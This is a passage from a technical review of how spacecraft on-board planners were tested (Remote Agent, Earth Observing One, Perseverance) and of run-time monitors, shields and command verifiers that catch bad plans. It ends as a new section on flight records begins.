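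Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, had a computer find such related problems by analysing the planning model. For two states *s* and *t*, their method calculates a number *D*(*s*, *t*). If it is 3, for example, then reaching the goal from *t* must be possible at a cost at least 3 lower than the cheapest plan from *s*. The policy has a bug at *t* if

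*c*(*s*) − *c*(*t*) < *D*(*s*, *t*)

where *c* is the cost of the policy's own plan. Suppose the policy reaches the goal from *s* at a cost of 10. A plan from *t* should then cost at most 7. If the policy's plan from *t* costs 9, the difference is only 1, which is less than 3, so a cheaper plan must exist. *D* can also be negative, which allows comparisons with a state that is slightly easier than *t*. These oracles found bugs much faster than oracles that search for a better plan, and combining the two kinds almost always gave the best results.

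Steinmetz and Eisenhut tested learned policies on benchmark problems, so their numbers cannot be applied to a planner like Remote Agent's. Researchers have since used the same ideas to test programs that plan routes for many robots at once. In *Metamorphic Fuzzing for Multi Agent Path Finding Algorithms*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed both the maps and the robots' positions, and checked that each new problem was feasible before using it. They tested four route planners and found both missing solutions and poor ones. One planner, LaCAM*, could not solve 37 of the scenarios even with 30 seconds of parallel computing. For each planner, they also found more than 400 cases in which the solution was over 25 percent worse than it should have been. *Metamorphic Testing of an Autonomous Delivery Robots Scheduler* (2024) describes similar tests of a scheduler that Panasonic developed for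 delivery robots in a Japanese town. The testers could not always tell what the best schedule was.

Metamorphic tests are best suited to finding missing or inefficient plans. They are much less useful for finding errors in the domain model, because the planner's answers to two related problems may be consistent with each other and still both be wrong about the spacecraft. Finding such an error takes information from outside the model, such as the requirements that the spacecraft engineers reviewed for Remote Agent. A fuzzer is similarly limited by its designers' assumptions. If they believe that no turn lasts longer than 20 minutes, it can generate millions of problems without ever including an hour-long turn.

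## Testing the planners of Earth Observing One and Perseverance

The teams that tested the next two planners had long records of how people had operated the same spacecraft, which the Remote Agent team lacked. Earth Observing One (EO-1) had been in orbit for over two years when engineers began uploading parts of its science agent in 2003. Perseverance had been on Mars for more than two and a half years when its planner took over. EO-1's testers based almost all their tests on one routine, while Perseverance's mainly tested the planner one capability at a time.

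### Earth Observing One: variations on one routine

The EO-1 agent searched the satellite's images for events such as eruptions, floods and melting ice, and planned follow-up observations. Its planner starts with a plan that may break constraints and repairs one conflict at a time, for instance by moving or removing an activity (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005, *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*). An executive program then turns the plan into commands.

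The EO-1 agent was an experiment with little time or money for testing, so its team concentrated on catching wrong plans. In *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004) called a missed observation "unfortunate although tolerable", but would not accept any danger to the satellite. This priority suited EO-1, which could safely skip an image and passed over the same place at least ten times every 16 days.

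The Earth Observing One team first compared the domain model with the satellite's history. They gave the planner old observation requests and compared its commands with those the ground team had sent. If the planner put two commands in a different order, the model might lack a constraint. They also fed recorded telemetry back into the software to see whether commands had the effects and timing that the model predicted.

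The agent would also face situations that the ground team never had, so the team generated new test cases, each covering seven days of operations. Each case had 22 parameters for the satellite's state, such as whether an instrument cover was closed, and 16 for the mission, such as the length of an image or the time of a ground contact. Even two values for each of these 38 parameters would give 2³⁸ combinations, or about 275 billion.

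To reduce the number of test cases, the testers started from EO-1's usual routine. The satellite turned towards a target, took an image and turned back. After at most five images, it sent the data to Earth and cleared its recorder. Cichy and colleagues describe three sets of tests based on this routine.

The baseline set ran the routine with the expected values. The team knew what should happen, so any discrepancy was easy to trace.

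The stochastic set drew values at random from a bell curve around the expected value. The testers chose the width of the curve so that about 95 percent of the values fell within an acceptable range. For example, if an image should take 8 seconds and may vary by 4, the standard deviation is 2 seconds, and most simulated images take between 4 and 12 seconds. Other versions of the set favoured values outside the normal range.

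In the environmental set, conditions also changed while the plan was running. The simulator could respond to a command with a value the agent did not expect, or change any parameter at any time to imitate a fault.

The team had originally planned a more systematic first set of tests. *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, a 2003 test plan by Chien, Cichy and colleagues, proposed five values for each of 38 parameters. Changing one parameter at a time, as in Remote Agent's all-values tests, would take 1 + 38 × 4 = 153 cases. Each case covers 703 of the 17,575 possible pairs of values, so the team expected all-pairs selection to cover every pair in fewer than 100 cases. Cichy and colleagues do not mention pairs in 2004, and JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, from 2005, still describes the all-pairs tests as planned, so the team may never have run them.

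### How much testing EO-1's agent received

Most of the tests ran on ordinary workstations, which were fast and plentiful but had a different processor and operating system from the satellite. Before a version of the software could fly, it had to run for a minimum period on each kind of testbed without an identified failure:

| Testbed | Speed | What it could test | Failure-free operation required |
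|---|---|---|---|
| Linux and Solaris workstations | Faster than real time | The models, but not exact timing | 1 year |
| Single-board computers | Real time | Behaviour under the flight operating system | 1 month |
| Flight testbeds | Real time | Behaviour closest to that on the satellite | 1 week |

Each case covered a week, so the flight testbeds needed only one successful case to meet their requirement, even though they were the machines most likely to reveal timing errors.

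Cichy and colleagues do not say how many cases ran on each testbed, but they report that automated tests simulated more than six years of operations in the first six months. If every case lasted the full seven days, that would be a little over 300 cases, about as many as Remote Agent's planner received. JPL estimated that there was time for about 2,400 cases at two hours each, after setting aside two-thirds of the testing period to examine results and repeat old tests.

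On the workstations, a simulator checked each plan against the planner's own model, so it could not reveal an error in that model. For example, Cichy and colleagues write that the cover of Hyperion, one of the satellite's imaging instruments, must be open during calibration, but the constraint they print requires it to be "closed". The executive's check, which the team generated automatically from the planner's model, requires the same. The mistake may be only in the text, but if it was in the model, a plan to calibrate with the cover closed would have passed both checks.

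The team also wrote a safety monitor without using the planner's or the executive's models. It checked the actual commands for violations of safety rules, such as leaving Hyperion on for more than 19 minutes. This made it a much better test oracle for wrong plans. However, the rules came from the same safety review that had shaped the models, so a danger the reviewers overlooked could be missing from both.

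### What flight revealed about the EO-1 tests

Cichy and colleagues do not report how many defects each test set found, so their methods cannot be compared with Remote Agent's by defect count. JPL does describe errors that appeared only in flight. When the agent began taking images, the command to start recording reached the instruments several seconds late, a significant delay for an eight-second image. The flight testbeds simulated the instruments in software that did not reproduce the delay. Engineers corrected the model so that the command went out earlier.

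The engineers had also guessed how long the on-board image analysis would take. Their earlier trials had used Linux computers several orders of magnitude faster than the flight testbeds, and those testbeds had no real data recorder. After flying the software, they put the true durations into the model.

An inaccurate testbed can also raise false alarms. In several ground tests, the satellite's main computer restarted when the agent tried to send engineering data to Earth. Such a restart had never happened in orbit. Engineers eventually produced the same restart with ordinary ground commands, which showed that the testbed, not the agent, was at fault.

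By July 2005, about 25 anomalies had affected the agent in flight, and four of them had led to lost images. Modelling errors were the most common type. JPL explains that tests missed many of them because the mission had no high-fidelity testbed and its simulators were based on wrong assumptions about the satellite. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005), in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, also observed that most planner errors are in domain models. Running more random cases on the same simulators would not have exposed the late instrument commands, because every case would have contained the same wrong delay.

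### Why scenarios were not enough for a rover

Reich and Chien call EO-1's approach scenario testing, because it begins with a whole mission scenario and varies it. They judged this insufficient for Perseverance because the rover and its mission are much more complex, conditions on the surface of Mars vary more than those in orbit, and a rover's activities are less predictable than a satellite's. EO-1's routine included every kind of action its agent would command, but a rover that drives, photographs distant rocks, examines nearby ones and collects samples cannot perform every kind of action in a single sol.

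Perseverance's planner also controls more of the vehicle. Besides ordering activities, it manages heating and the battery. The rover uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake, so the planner has to schedule sleep as well as work. The planner does not control the communication periods, and it carries out an activity by starting a sequence of commands written by people.

A second program, the plan controller, does the executive's work of starting and stopping activities. It runs about once a second and can move activities without asking for a new schedule, an ability the engineers call flexible execution. Suppose a panorama is scheduled to end at 11:00, when a drive is due to begin. If the panorama ends at 10:55, the controller can start the drive early, provided the motors are warm, enough energy is available and the ground team's constraints allow it. If the panorama runs until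 11:05, the controller can delay the drive. If the delay becomes too long, the controller vetoes the drive and the planner looks for another time.

Larger deviations trigger a new scheduling cycle. The planner doesn't place new activities in the commit window, a short period at the start of the schedule, because their start times might pass before it finishes calculating. The controller decides whether activities already committed for that period can begin.

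Each new cycle can change the course of the sol. Reich and Chien report an average of about 16 cycles per sol in flight, and as many as 55. If each of 16 cycles had only two possible outcomes, a sol could unfold in 65,536 ways, and one run of a scenario would cover only one.

The team therefore relied mainly on functional tests, which target one capability at a time, such as waking the rover or respecting a limit on battery charge. A functional test can create an awkward situation directly instead of waiting for it to occur during a simulated sol. Scenario tests, based on complete plans, were secondary but still necessary, because two capabilities that work separately may interfere with each other.

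### The Perseverance test campaign

*In OBP We Trust* (2024), by Parjan and Gaines, describes how engineers tested the first release of the On Board Planner (OBP), mostly in spring 2022. The engineers turned the planner's purposes into 154 requirements and checked them with 32 groups of tests. A table linked each requirement to the groups that provided evidence for it, often several. Before the tests were run, testers and software engineers reviewed whether the proposed cases would test the requirements adequately.

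A requirement with no test stands out in the table, so gaps are easier to see than in a collection of random scenarios. But the table doesn't show how many different situations the tests covered, since one successful case fills an entry just as fifty would.

The team used four test venues, from a light simulation to a nearly identical rover on Earth:

| Venue | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
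| Plansim | The planner's flight software | Trying out test cases quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most of the official tests |
| Mission System Testbed | All the flight software and the flight computer | Measuring performance, and testing heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle System Testbed | The whole rover, including battery, heaters, motors and instruments | Driving, taking images and other complete activities |

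The Workstation Testset was the practical compromise. It ran six times faster than real time according to Parjan and Gaines, and eight times faster according to a later paper by Reich and Chien, so simulating a sol took roughly three to four hours. Engineers could also skip ahead and run several tests at once. But a simulated computer gives weaker evidence about whether the planner will finish on time, so the team moved performance tests to the Mission System Testbed.

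Parjan and Gaines report that the team found and resolved 57 anomalies during the campaign. Programmers resolved some by changing the software, and testers then repeated the situations that had caused the problems. For others, the team chose a workaround, such as a new flight rule for the operators. This leaves the fault in the software, and a flight rule depends on operators following it.

In February 2025, Reich and Chien gave slightly different totals of 35 groups, 182 test cases and 59 problem reports. They counted only 139 requirements, together with software guidance items, so the two accounts presumably define a requirement differently. The groups averaged about five cases each, which is few for a system with so many possible outcomes, but the cases were carefully chosen and many simulated more than one sol.

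Software set up and ran the test cases and helped to analyse the telemetry, but engineers still had to look through the results for anything unexpected. Human reviewers can notice odd behaviour that an automatic check would pass because no written rule forbids it. This review was laborious, because the team repeated a large share of the tests for each new version of the flight software and looked for differences from the earlier results. Parjan and Gaines wanted to automate a smaller, representative set of tests to reduce this work.

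### One test, step by step

One group of tests checked that the planner respects dependencies, which are conditions that link one activity to the outcome of another. In this case, there were five activities:

- A and B had no dependencies.
- C required A to succeed and B to finish.
- D required C to be "finished or not scheduled".
- E required D to be "finished or not scheduled".

An activity counts as finished whether it succeeds or fails. The first schedule included A, B and C. While the plan was running, the test engineer sent a command that made A fail. C could no longer meet its first condition, whatever happened to B, so the planner dropped C from the next schedule. This made D's condition true, so D could run and E could follow it.

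The case linked activities the way the rover's driving team would. The last two dependencies fixed the order, since the planner might otherwise have moved D and E ahead of C. The loss of C still did not stop everything after it.

A related test shows that the wording of a requirement can determine whether an activity runs. In a chain of four activities, the second ran so long that it left no time for the third. The fourth still ran when it required the third to be "finished or not scheduled", but not when it required the third to be "finished", because the third had never started.

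Operators have to choose the right condition for each pair of activities. If C is a drive and D is a photograph of the landscape afterward, D may be worth taking even if the drive never happened. If C puts the robotic arm away and D is a drive, D should require C to succeed. A condition that is too strict can cause a missing activity, and one that is too loose can cause a wrong plan. The tests can confirm that the planner follows a condition, but not that an operator has chosen the right one.

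When an activity depends on something unknown, the designers preferred to risk leaving it out rather than running it wrongly. If an activity named in a condition is not in the current plan or the previous two, the software treats the condition as false. It does so even for the condition "X has not been scheduled", which would seem to be true when X does not exist, and the team tested this case as well. An operator who enters the wrong identifier may therefore lose an activity, but will not release one by accident.

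Another group tested the limit on how many activities the planner considers at once. The testers set the limit to ten and supplied 20 activities, including one whose permitted time had already passed. The first schedule correctly contained the eleventh activity in order of priority, which showed that the expired one had not taken up a place. If expired activities counted toward the limit, ten of them could keep the planner from considering anything else.

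### What happens to an activity that does not fit

An activity that the planner drops, or that the controller vetoes because of a long delay, can return in a later cycle if its permitted time has not run out. If an activity runs past its cutoff time, the controller aborts it and runs a sequence of clean-up commands. The activity then counts as finished, and the rest of the plan can continue.

To find out why the planner left something out, engineers can use a tool that reruns the scheduling code on Earth from the conditions recorded in flight. Reich and Chien say the tool shows every step of the scheduling decision, which is too much data for the rover to send home routinely. Remote Agent's analysts also had a record of the search, but it was much harder to interpret because that planner backtracked.

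Reich and Chien list groups of tests for timeliness and for interaction with the rover's fault protection, but neither they nor Parjan and Gaines describe a response to a scheduling cycle that returns no schedule at all. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of one activity than for the loss of a whole schedule.

### Why heating caused so much trouble

Several of the critical anomalies concerned heating, which Gaines describes as "by far the most complicated part" of the planner. The rover has to preheat many of its mechanisms and keep them warm during use, and unnecessary heating wastes energy that other activities need.

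Suppose two activities use the same motors an hour apart. The planner can keep the motors warm in between or let them cool and heat them again. The better choice depends on the air temperature and the length of the gap. If the first activity runs long, or the planner moves the second, the answer may change while the heaters are on. The planner then has to make a new schedule with some of the heating already begun.

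Sleep also complicates heating, because some heaters can work while the rover sleeps but others need it awake. When heating continues into a sleep period, the flight computer hands control to a separate electronic unit and takes it back later. If heating stops too early, engineers cannot be sure how far the heat has spread through the mechanism, so a single sensor's reading may be misleading.

The air is also sometimes too cold for the heaters to warm a device enough, and sometimes warm enough that no heating is needed. The planner has to recognise the warm periods because unnecessary heating could push the rover over its power limit. Parjan and Gaines attribute the anomalies to the complexity of the planner's connection with the heating system, which involves several tables of temperatures and durations and the rover's transitions between sleeping and waking.

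The testers created difficult cases, such as a cold morning or an unusually slow warm-up, by feeding false temperatures to the simulated sensors and altering the heating tables. Temperatures were simulated at three of the four venues. The test rover, the most realistic venue, had real heaters, but it could not fully reproduce the conditions that made heating difficult because Earth's air is much warmer and denser than Mars's.

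### Real plans instead of random ones

Engineers often use Monte Carlo simulation to test systems under uncertain conditions. They choose a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity, such as a drive's duration or the battery's charge, then run the simulation many times, each time with values drawn at random from those distributions. EO-1's stochastic tests worked this way. The Perseverance team planned formal Monte Carlo tests but dropped them.

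Reich and Chien explain that real flight plans and data had taken their place. By the time of the campaign, the rover had operated on Mars for about 500 sols under the old fixed timetables. The team converted hundreds of its plans for the new planner and ran them in simulation, using what they had learned about temperatures, battery charge and the length of activities. The plans included drives, sampling, and observations of distant and nearby targets. For sols 385 to 410, when the rover was covering ground quickly, engineers also estimated how far it could have driven with the planner in control.

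Testing with real data instead of random draws was reasonable, because a Monte Carlo test is only as good as its distributions. Real data can correct a wrong assumption, like the one the Remote Agent testers made about the length of turns. They also preserve correlations that random draws can miss. On a cold morning, for example, heating takes longer and leaves less charge in the battery. Because operators wrote the plans for actual work on Mars, the tests concentrated on combinations of activities that the rover was likely to need again.

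But a recorded plan reflects the system it was written for. Under fixed timetables, operators left generous gaps and did not use dependencies or flexible start times. With the planner, they could write denser plans. For example, system tests during the campaign showed that plans for several sols needed more activities than the team had expected, so the engineers brought forward a feature planned for the second release.

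A recording also cannot show the consequences of a new decision. If the old rover drove at noon and the planner sends it at eleven, the recorded motor temperatures and battery charge no longer apply. A simulator has to calculate what would have happened, which brings any wrong assumptions in the simulator back into the test. Cichy and colleagues had met the same limit on EO-1. They also compared their planner with past command sequences, but concluded that this "would not be enough".

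Rare conditions may be absent from the record. An event with a one in a thousand chance of occurring on any sol has about a 61 percent chance of never occurring in 500 sols. The plans that Parjan and Gaines mention came from sols 100 to 600, about three-quarters of a Martian year, so they did not include every season. The rover was also young. As its power source weakens and its mechanisms wear, the planner will have to work with less energy and perhaps slower activities.

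Functional tests cover part of this gap, because an engineer can set the battery low or the temperature to an extreme value, but they are less likely to cover several moderate deviations that occur together. Randomly varying the recorded plans could have tested more of these combinations while keeping the realism of the originals. At eight times real time, a thousand simulated sols would take about 3,100 hours, or less than a week on 20 copies of the Workstation Testset. Reviewing the results would probably have been more work than running the simulations, because without an automatic oracle, engineers would have had to examine a thousand results and explain every missing activity.

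Reich and Chien remark that Monte Carlo testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing, when there were no plans from the surface to replay. The same applies to any mission that needs its planner from the first day. For a spacecraft making a single flyby of Neptune, engineers would have no plans from earlier flybys to replay and would have to rely on simulated conditions.

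## Checks on board that catch a bad plan or replace a missing one

Tests before flight cover only a small share of the plans an on-board planner could produce. A second program on the spacecraft can check each new plan and block it if it breaks a rule. This helps most when the checker is much smaller than the planner, because engineers can then verify the checker more fully.

Checking a finished plan is usually easier than finding one, and engineers can do the hardest part of the checking before flight. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), for example, the safety proofs are done before operation, so the monitor only has to evaluate a formula while the system runs. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, the idea of letting an unverified program act only under the supervision of a simpler, verified one goes back to the Simplex architecture,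 which Sha described in 2001.

### The layers on Earth Observing One

EO-1's science agent worked in layers, and each layer checked the output of the one above it. The 2003 test plan by Chien and colleagues describes them in this order:

1. The planner scheduled activities on a scale of tens of minutes, following its domain model.
2. The executive turned activities into commands on a scale of seconds. It checked the satellite's state before starting an activity.
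3. The satellite's command software received these commands through a small program called the bridge. Controllers could tell the bridge to block all the agent's commands or shut the agent down.
4. Fault protection rejected dangerous commands from any source. If the satellite was already in danger, it ran a prepared sequence to reach a safe state.

Experts on each part of the satellite studied the commands the agent could send and listed the possible hazards. For each hazard, they looked for safeguards in the planner, the executive, the flight software and the operators' procedures. The team then built every safeguard it could with reasonable effort.

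One hazard was a turn that exposed the instruments to the Sun. The planner could schedule turns only when the instrument covers were closed, and the executive blocked any turn while a cover was open. If a command still pointed the instruments at the Sun, fault protection aborted the turn.

The layer that stops a dangerous turn depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose the plan closes a cover at 10:00 and starts a turn at 10:05, but the cover jams. The plan satisfies the planner's model, so the planner does not reject it. At 10:05, the executive detects that the cover is open and blocks the turn. If a faulty sensor reports the cover as closed, the executive lets the turn begin, and only fault protection can stop it. Fault protection can do this if it detects the danger from the satellite's orientation and does not rely on the faulty sensor.

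Many of the executive's checks came from the planner's own model, but they were still useful because the executive applied each rule to the current state, while the planner had used a forecast. For example, EO-1's recorder could hold 63 files. The planner might predict that it would contain 50 and schedule an observation that added eight. If the satellite then failed to clear some old files and 60 remained, the executive would calculate a total of 68 and not start recording.

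Chien and colleagues acknowledged that fault protection was "not foolproof". They did not want the agent to send a hazardous command even when they expected fault protection to catch it.

### Verifying a changed command sequence

*Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2020) proposed a separate program to check commands before a satellite executes them. Operators of observation satellites typically upload commands four to eight times a day, after testing them thoroughly on the ground. Under the proposal, they could send a short request, such as "download an image". Software on the satellite would expand the request into as many as 11 commands and insert them into the existing schedule.

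Inserting the commands well is a planning problem, because delaying one picture may mean a longer turn before the next. Mussot and colleagues thought that proving such software safe would be very complex, so they treat it as an untrusted source and have a "telecommand verifier" accept or reject the whole sequence of commands.

The verifier contains a small state diagram for each piece of equipment and each function. The radio's modulator, for instance, can be off, starting up, on or shutting down. It may start only if the amplifier is on, and it must stay on while the satellite sends an image to the ground.

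Suppose the modulator takes two computer cycles to start, and the sequence switches it on at cycle 10. The verifier checks that the amplifier is on, then marks the modulator as starting, and as on at cycle 12. It rejects the sequence if the download begins at cycle 11, but passes this part if the download begins at cycle 12. The same method catches a command to take a picture while the satellite is in its Sun-pointing mode, which could damage the camera.

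Mussot and colleagues give no processing times, but the method needs little computation. Each command has only one possible outcome in the model, so the verifier goes through the sequence once without backtracking. The controller on the first SPOT satellites ran at eight cycles per second, or 172,800 cycles for a six-hour schedule. A verifier that jumped from one event to the next would need only a few thousand steps for a thousand commands. The team mostly worked on the slower, cycle-by-cycle version because its code is easier to review.

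The model is also short enough for people to check. It condenses three pages of satellite requirements into two, which the team could review in a day. A program translates the model into Lustre, a language for control software, and a certified compiler can turn the result into several thousand lines of C. The translation into Lustre has not been proved correct, so someone still has to review the Lustre code.

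The method is this simple only when the exact duration of every activity is known. A verifier whose model contained the wrong delay for EO-1's recording command would have accepted the faulty timing. The method would be harder to use on a rover, where the time a drive takes depends on the terrain.

### How run-time assurance works

In run-time assurance, a simple monitor overrides a complex controller when a safety limit is about to be broken. The monitor has to act early enough for a backup to prevent the breach.

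Consider a small satellite inspecting a larger object that it must not approach too closely. If it can brake at *a* metres per second squared and is *d* metres from the forbidden zone, its highest safe approach speed is

*v* = √(2*ad*)

This ignores the effects of orbital motion. With *a* = 0.01 and *d* = 50, the limit is 1 metre per second. Run-time assurance then works as follows:

1. **Monitor.** The satellite is 50 metres from the zone and approaching at 0.9 metres per second. The monitor reads these values and the controller's next command.
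2. **Predict.** The command would raise the speed to 1.2 metres per second. Stopping would then take 72 metres, so the satellite would enter the zone.
3. **Switch.** The monitor blocks the command, and a backup controller begins to brake.
4. **Return.** The monitor keeps testing the main controller's commands. At 40 metres, the controller asks for 0.5 metres per second, which is below the new limit of 0.89, so the monitor gives it back control.

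Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, point out that any safety claim depends on the monitor being correct, the backup being safe, and the switch happening under conditions where the backup still works. In the example, if the brake were weaker than the assumed 0.01 metres per second squared, the calculated limit would be too high.

A monitor can also change a command only as much as necessary to make it safe, as *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) explains. In the example, it would reduce the requested 1.2 metres per second to 1.0. Engineers call this a safety filter. Pilone and Bucchioni (2026), in *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well*, tested one on a simulated inspection satellite, using a speed limit of the same form. The satellite entered the forbidden zone in 33 percent of episodes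 without the filter and in none of 2,000 episodes with it.

Engineers can guard against some hazards without predicting what a plan will do. *LeLaR* (2025) describes a learned controller that steered the small satellite InnoCube in orbit. A faulty controller could have spun the satellite at more than 20 degrees per second, so engineers limited the torque and speed of its reaction wheels, which restricts how fast the satellite can turn whatever the controller commands.

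Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that a safeguard with access only to waypoints cannot directly enforce limits on torque or speed. It also tends to intervene unnecessarily. A planner's output is more general than waypoints and further removed from the motors and thrusters, so a mission may need one check for the plan and another for the commands that carry it out.

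### A learned controller goes from simulation to orbit

A paper by Hobbs and colleagues, published in October 2026, follows a neural network from its first simulations to a flight on a small satellite. Most of the team were at the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation. The network had to point a sensor in a chosen direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. It is a controller rather than a planner, because it repeatedly chose the next direction to point in and did not assemble a timed set of activities.

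The team tested the network in stages, each with more of the real system:

| Stage | What the team used | Number of tests | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Textbook equations of motion | Thousands | No specific fault |
| Detailed simulation | A model of the test satellite | Not stated | No specific fault |
| Processor test | The spacecraft processor and a simulated satellite | 10 | Commands too frequent, and an error in calculating them |
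| Hardware test | The processor, a copy of the satellite's attitude control board and a simulated satellite | 8 | No specific fault |

The processor tests showed that the satellite needed more time to settle between turns, so the team made the commands less frequent. The tests could reveal this because they ran in a closed loop, where each command changed the simulated satellite's orientation and therefore the network's next input. The hardware tests did not include faulty sensors or actuators, so they give little evidence of how the network would perform if one failed.

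In orbit, the sensor stayed more than 45 degrees from the Sun. The network was also supposed to keep the sensor within 30 degrees of the target direction, but after about 1,250 seconds it turned the sensor further away to avoid the Sun. Avoiding the Sun was the right priority. If the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the target direction, no orientation can meet both requirements.

The team also used a "watchdog", a statistical model that uses the network's internal activity to predict whether the network will meet its requirements. On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, roughly 350 seconds before the pointing failure. Such a warning could give a spacecraft time to switch to a backup, but the watchdog does not make the switch itself.

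Orientation in the simulations was typically within 5 degrees of the flight data. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, so it shows that the simulators were accurate but not that anyone had predicted the flight. Hobbs and colleagues left the performance of their run-time safeguard to a later paper. The published result therefore supports the staged testing and the network's own avoidance of the Sun, but does not show that a safeguard can correct a bad decision in orbit.

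### Shields for learned schedulers

In *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained neural networks to choose a simulated satellite's next activity. The options were to photograph one of the next 32 targets, send data to Earth, charge the battery or slow down the reaction wheels. A run ended in failure if the battery emptied or a wheel turned too fast.

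They added a shield, a program that replaces an activity likely to cause one of these failures. It checked the satellite every 60 seconds, even in the middle of an activity. Three of the four shields followed designs in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024). These use a simplified model that divides battery charge and wheel speed into ranges, with the probabilities of moving between ranges taken from simulations. The simplest allows an activity only if the next state will be safe. Another also requires a safe activity to be available afterwards. The third requires the estimated probability of staying safe to exceed a threshold.

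Engineers wrote the fourth shield by hand. It starts charging the battery when the remaining charge may not last through the satellite's next pass into the Earth's shadow, and it slows the wheels when they reach 70 percent of their maximum speed. If both problems occur together, it charges the battery first, so a wheel could exceed its limit.

The networks had trained on runs of three orbits, and the researchers tested them on runs of 90:

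| How the network was trained | Failed without a shield | Failed with a shield | How often the three model-based shields intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under normal conditions | 50.2% | 0 to 0.33% | About 6% of actions |
| With stronger disturbances | 23.3% | 0% | Less than 3.7% |
| With no need to protect the battery or wheels | 100% | 0 to 0.5% | About 37 to 38% |

The shields prevented nearly all the failures, even for the network that had never learned to protect the satellite. Without a shield, the satellite survived an average of only 2.4 orbits under that network. Even with a shield, the network charged the satellite only when the shield forced it to, sometimes over areas full of targets. When there were many targets, it collected less than the more cautious networks.

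Two of the three model-based shields each failed in about 0.2 percent of runs with the normally trained network. The hand-written shield failed in 0.33 percent. If each shield had 600 runs, as the test design implies, the difference is one failure, which is too small to show that either kind is safer. Reed and colleagues describe the model-based shields' guarantees as probabilistic, and those guarantees apply to a simplified model of the satellite.

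A scheduler can also exclude forbidden activities before it chooses. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory* (Zhang, Craig and Waldrop, 2026) describes a learned scheduler that the mission has used by default from its start. At each step, about 90 percent of the possible activities would break a rule, and the software gives them a probability of zero. It enforces power and temperature limits this way, but uses only rewards and penalties to encourage the scheduler to include mandatory observations, so it protects better against a wrong schedule than an incomplete one. Training takes less than six hours, so the team can retrain the scheduler when the rules change.

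Engineers have proposed similar arrangements for language models. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) describes a scheme in which a model proposes a sequence of actions, conventional programs check whether it is physically possible, and flight software or ground operators give final permission. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) puts a model that translates instructions into a formal planning language under a verified run-time shield. Flight evidence for such systems is scarce. Lu and colleagues reviewed 203 papers on learned decision-making for spacecraft and found that most of the evidence came from simulations.

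For the two Perseverance drives of December 2025, NASA used Anthropic's Claude models on Earth, rather than on board, to analyse orbital images and terrain slopes and choose waypoints, the points through which the rover should drive. After engineers had checked the routes in simulation, Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. If the engineers had found a fault, they could have corrected the route or had people plan it instead. An on-board checker has a much smaller computer and may have only seconds to decide. The drives show that a generative model can produce a usable route, but they did not test whether a spacecraft could safely check one by itself.

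### Mistakes that the checker shares

A checker offers little protection if it uses the same wrong information as the planner, which is why DART's collision avoidance failed. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can repeat a planner's failure if both rely on the same corrupted camera images or map. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a shared fault in memory, power or processor scheduling can disable a controller and its safeguard together.

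In Pilone and Bucchioni's simulations, one planner could let the satellite drift to save fuel but had no way to record where the satellite had drifted. It calculated each new manoeuvre from the last position it had commanded, and the satellite entered the forbidden zone in 32.5 percent of episodes. A filter could block such a manoeuvre if it had the satellite's true position, but if it used the planner's false position, it would miscalculate the distance to the zone and might let the manoeuvre through.

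Separate sensors reduce this risk. Separately written software does too, because two copies of one program contain the same bugs. Neither helps with a hazard that nobody has listed. The verifier designed by Mussot and colleagues does not check the geometry of each picture, so it would accept a well-ordered sequence that photographs the wrong place. A shield that monitors only the battery and wheels would not stop a satellite from pointing its camera at the Sun.

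### What happens after a rejection

When a checker rejects a plan, the spacecraft has no approved plan. Even a low rate of false rejections can matter if the planner runs often. If a checker on Perseverance wrongly rejected 1 percent of good schedules, and the errors were independent, then with 16 scheduling cycles per sol, about 15 percent of sols would include at least one false rejection. A rover could usually wait for the next cycle. Mussot and colleagues note that an observation satellite can take hours or days to recover from a safe mode, so they want their verifier to accept as many safe sequences as possible.

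A shield sometimes has no action available that is guaranteed to be safe. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) reports 1,000 simulated satellite runs in which every shielded satellite stayed safe for ten orbits and every unshielded one failed. Yet in 20.4 percent of the states in the shield's model, no action was guaranteed to meet the safety requirement. The shield may have worked by keeping the satellite out of those states, but a sudden breakdown could still put it in one.

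Stopping can also be unsafe. Pilone and Bucchioni point out that an inspection satellite keeps drifting when its thrusters are off, and may drift into the forbidden zone. Its fallback must be a manoeuvre that leads to a safe path, and the satellite must keep enough fuel for it.

The fallback can also be an earlier plan or a simple one that engineers tested before flight. The satellite in Mussot and colleagues' proposal could keep its old schedule if the verifier rejected the new one and the old one was still valid. For an orbit insertion, engineers could store a basic sequence for the engine burn, which the spacecraft could use whether the planner produced a bad plan or none at all.

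The stored sequence needs a latest start time. If the engine must fire at 12:00 and the sequence takes 20 minutes to turn the spacecraft and prepare the engine, the sequence must start by 11:40. If checking a new plan takes five minutes, the planner must deliver the plan by 11:35. A timer can start the stored sequence at 11:40 unless the checker has approved the new plan.

To avoid a failed fallback like Hitomi's, engineers have to test this switch from a low battery, a wrong orientation or a half-finished activity.

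## What flight records show, and how little zero failures prove

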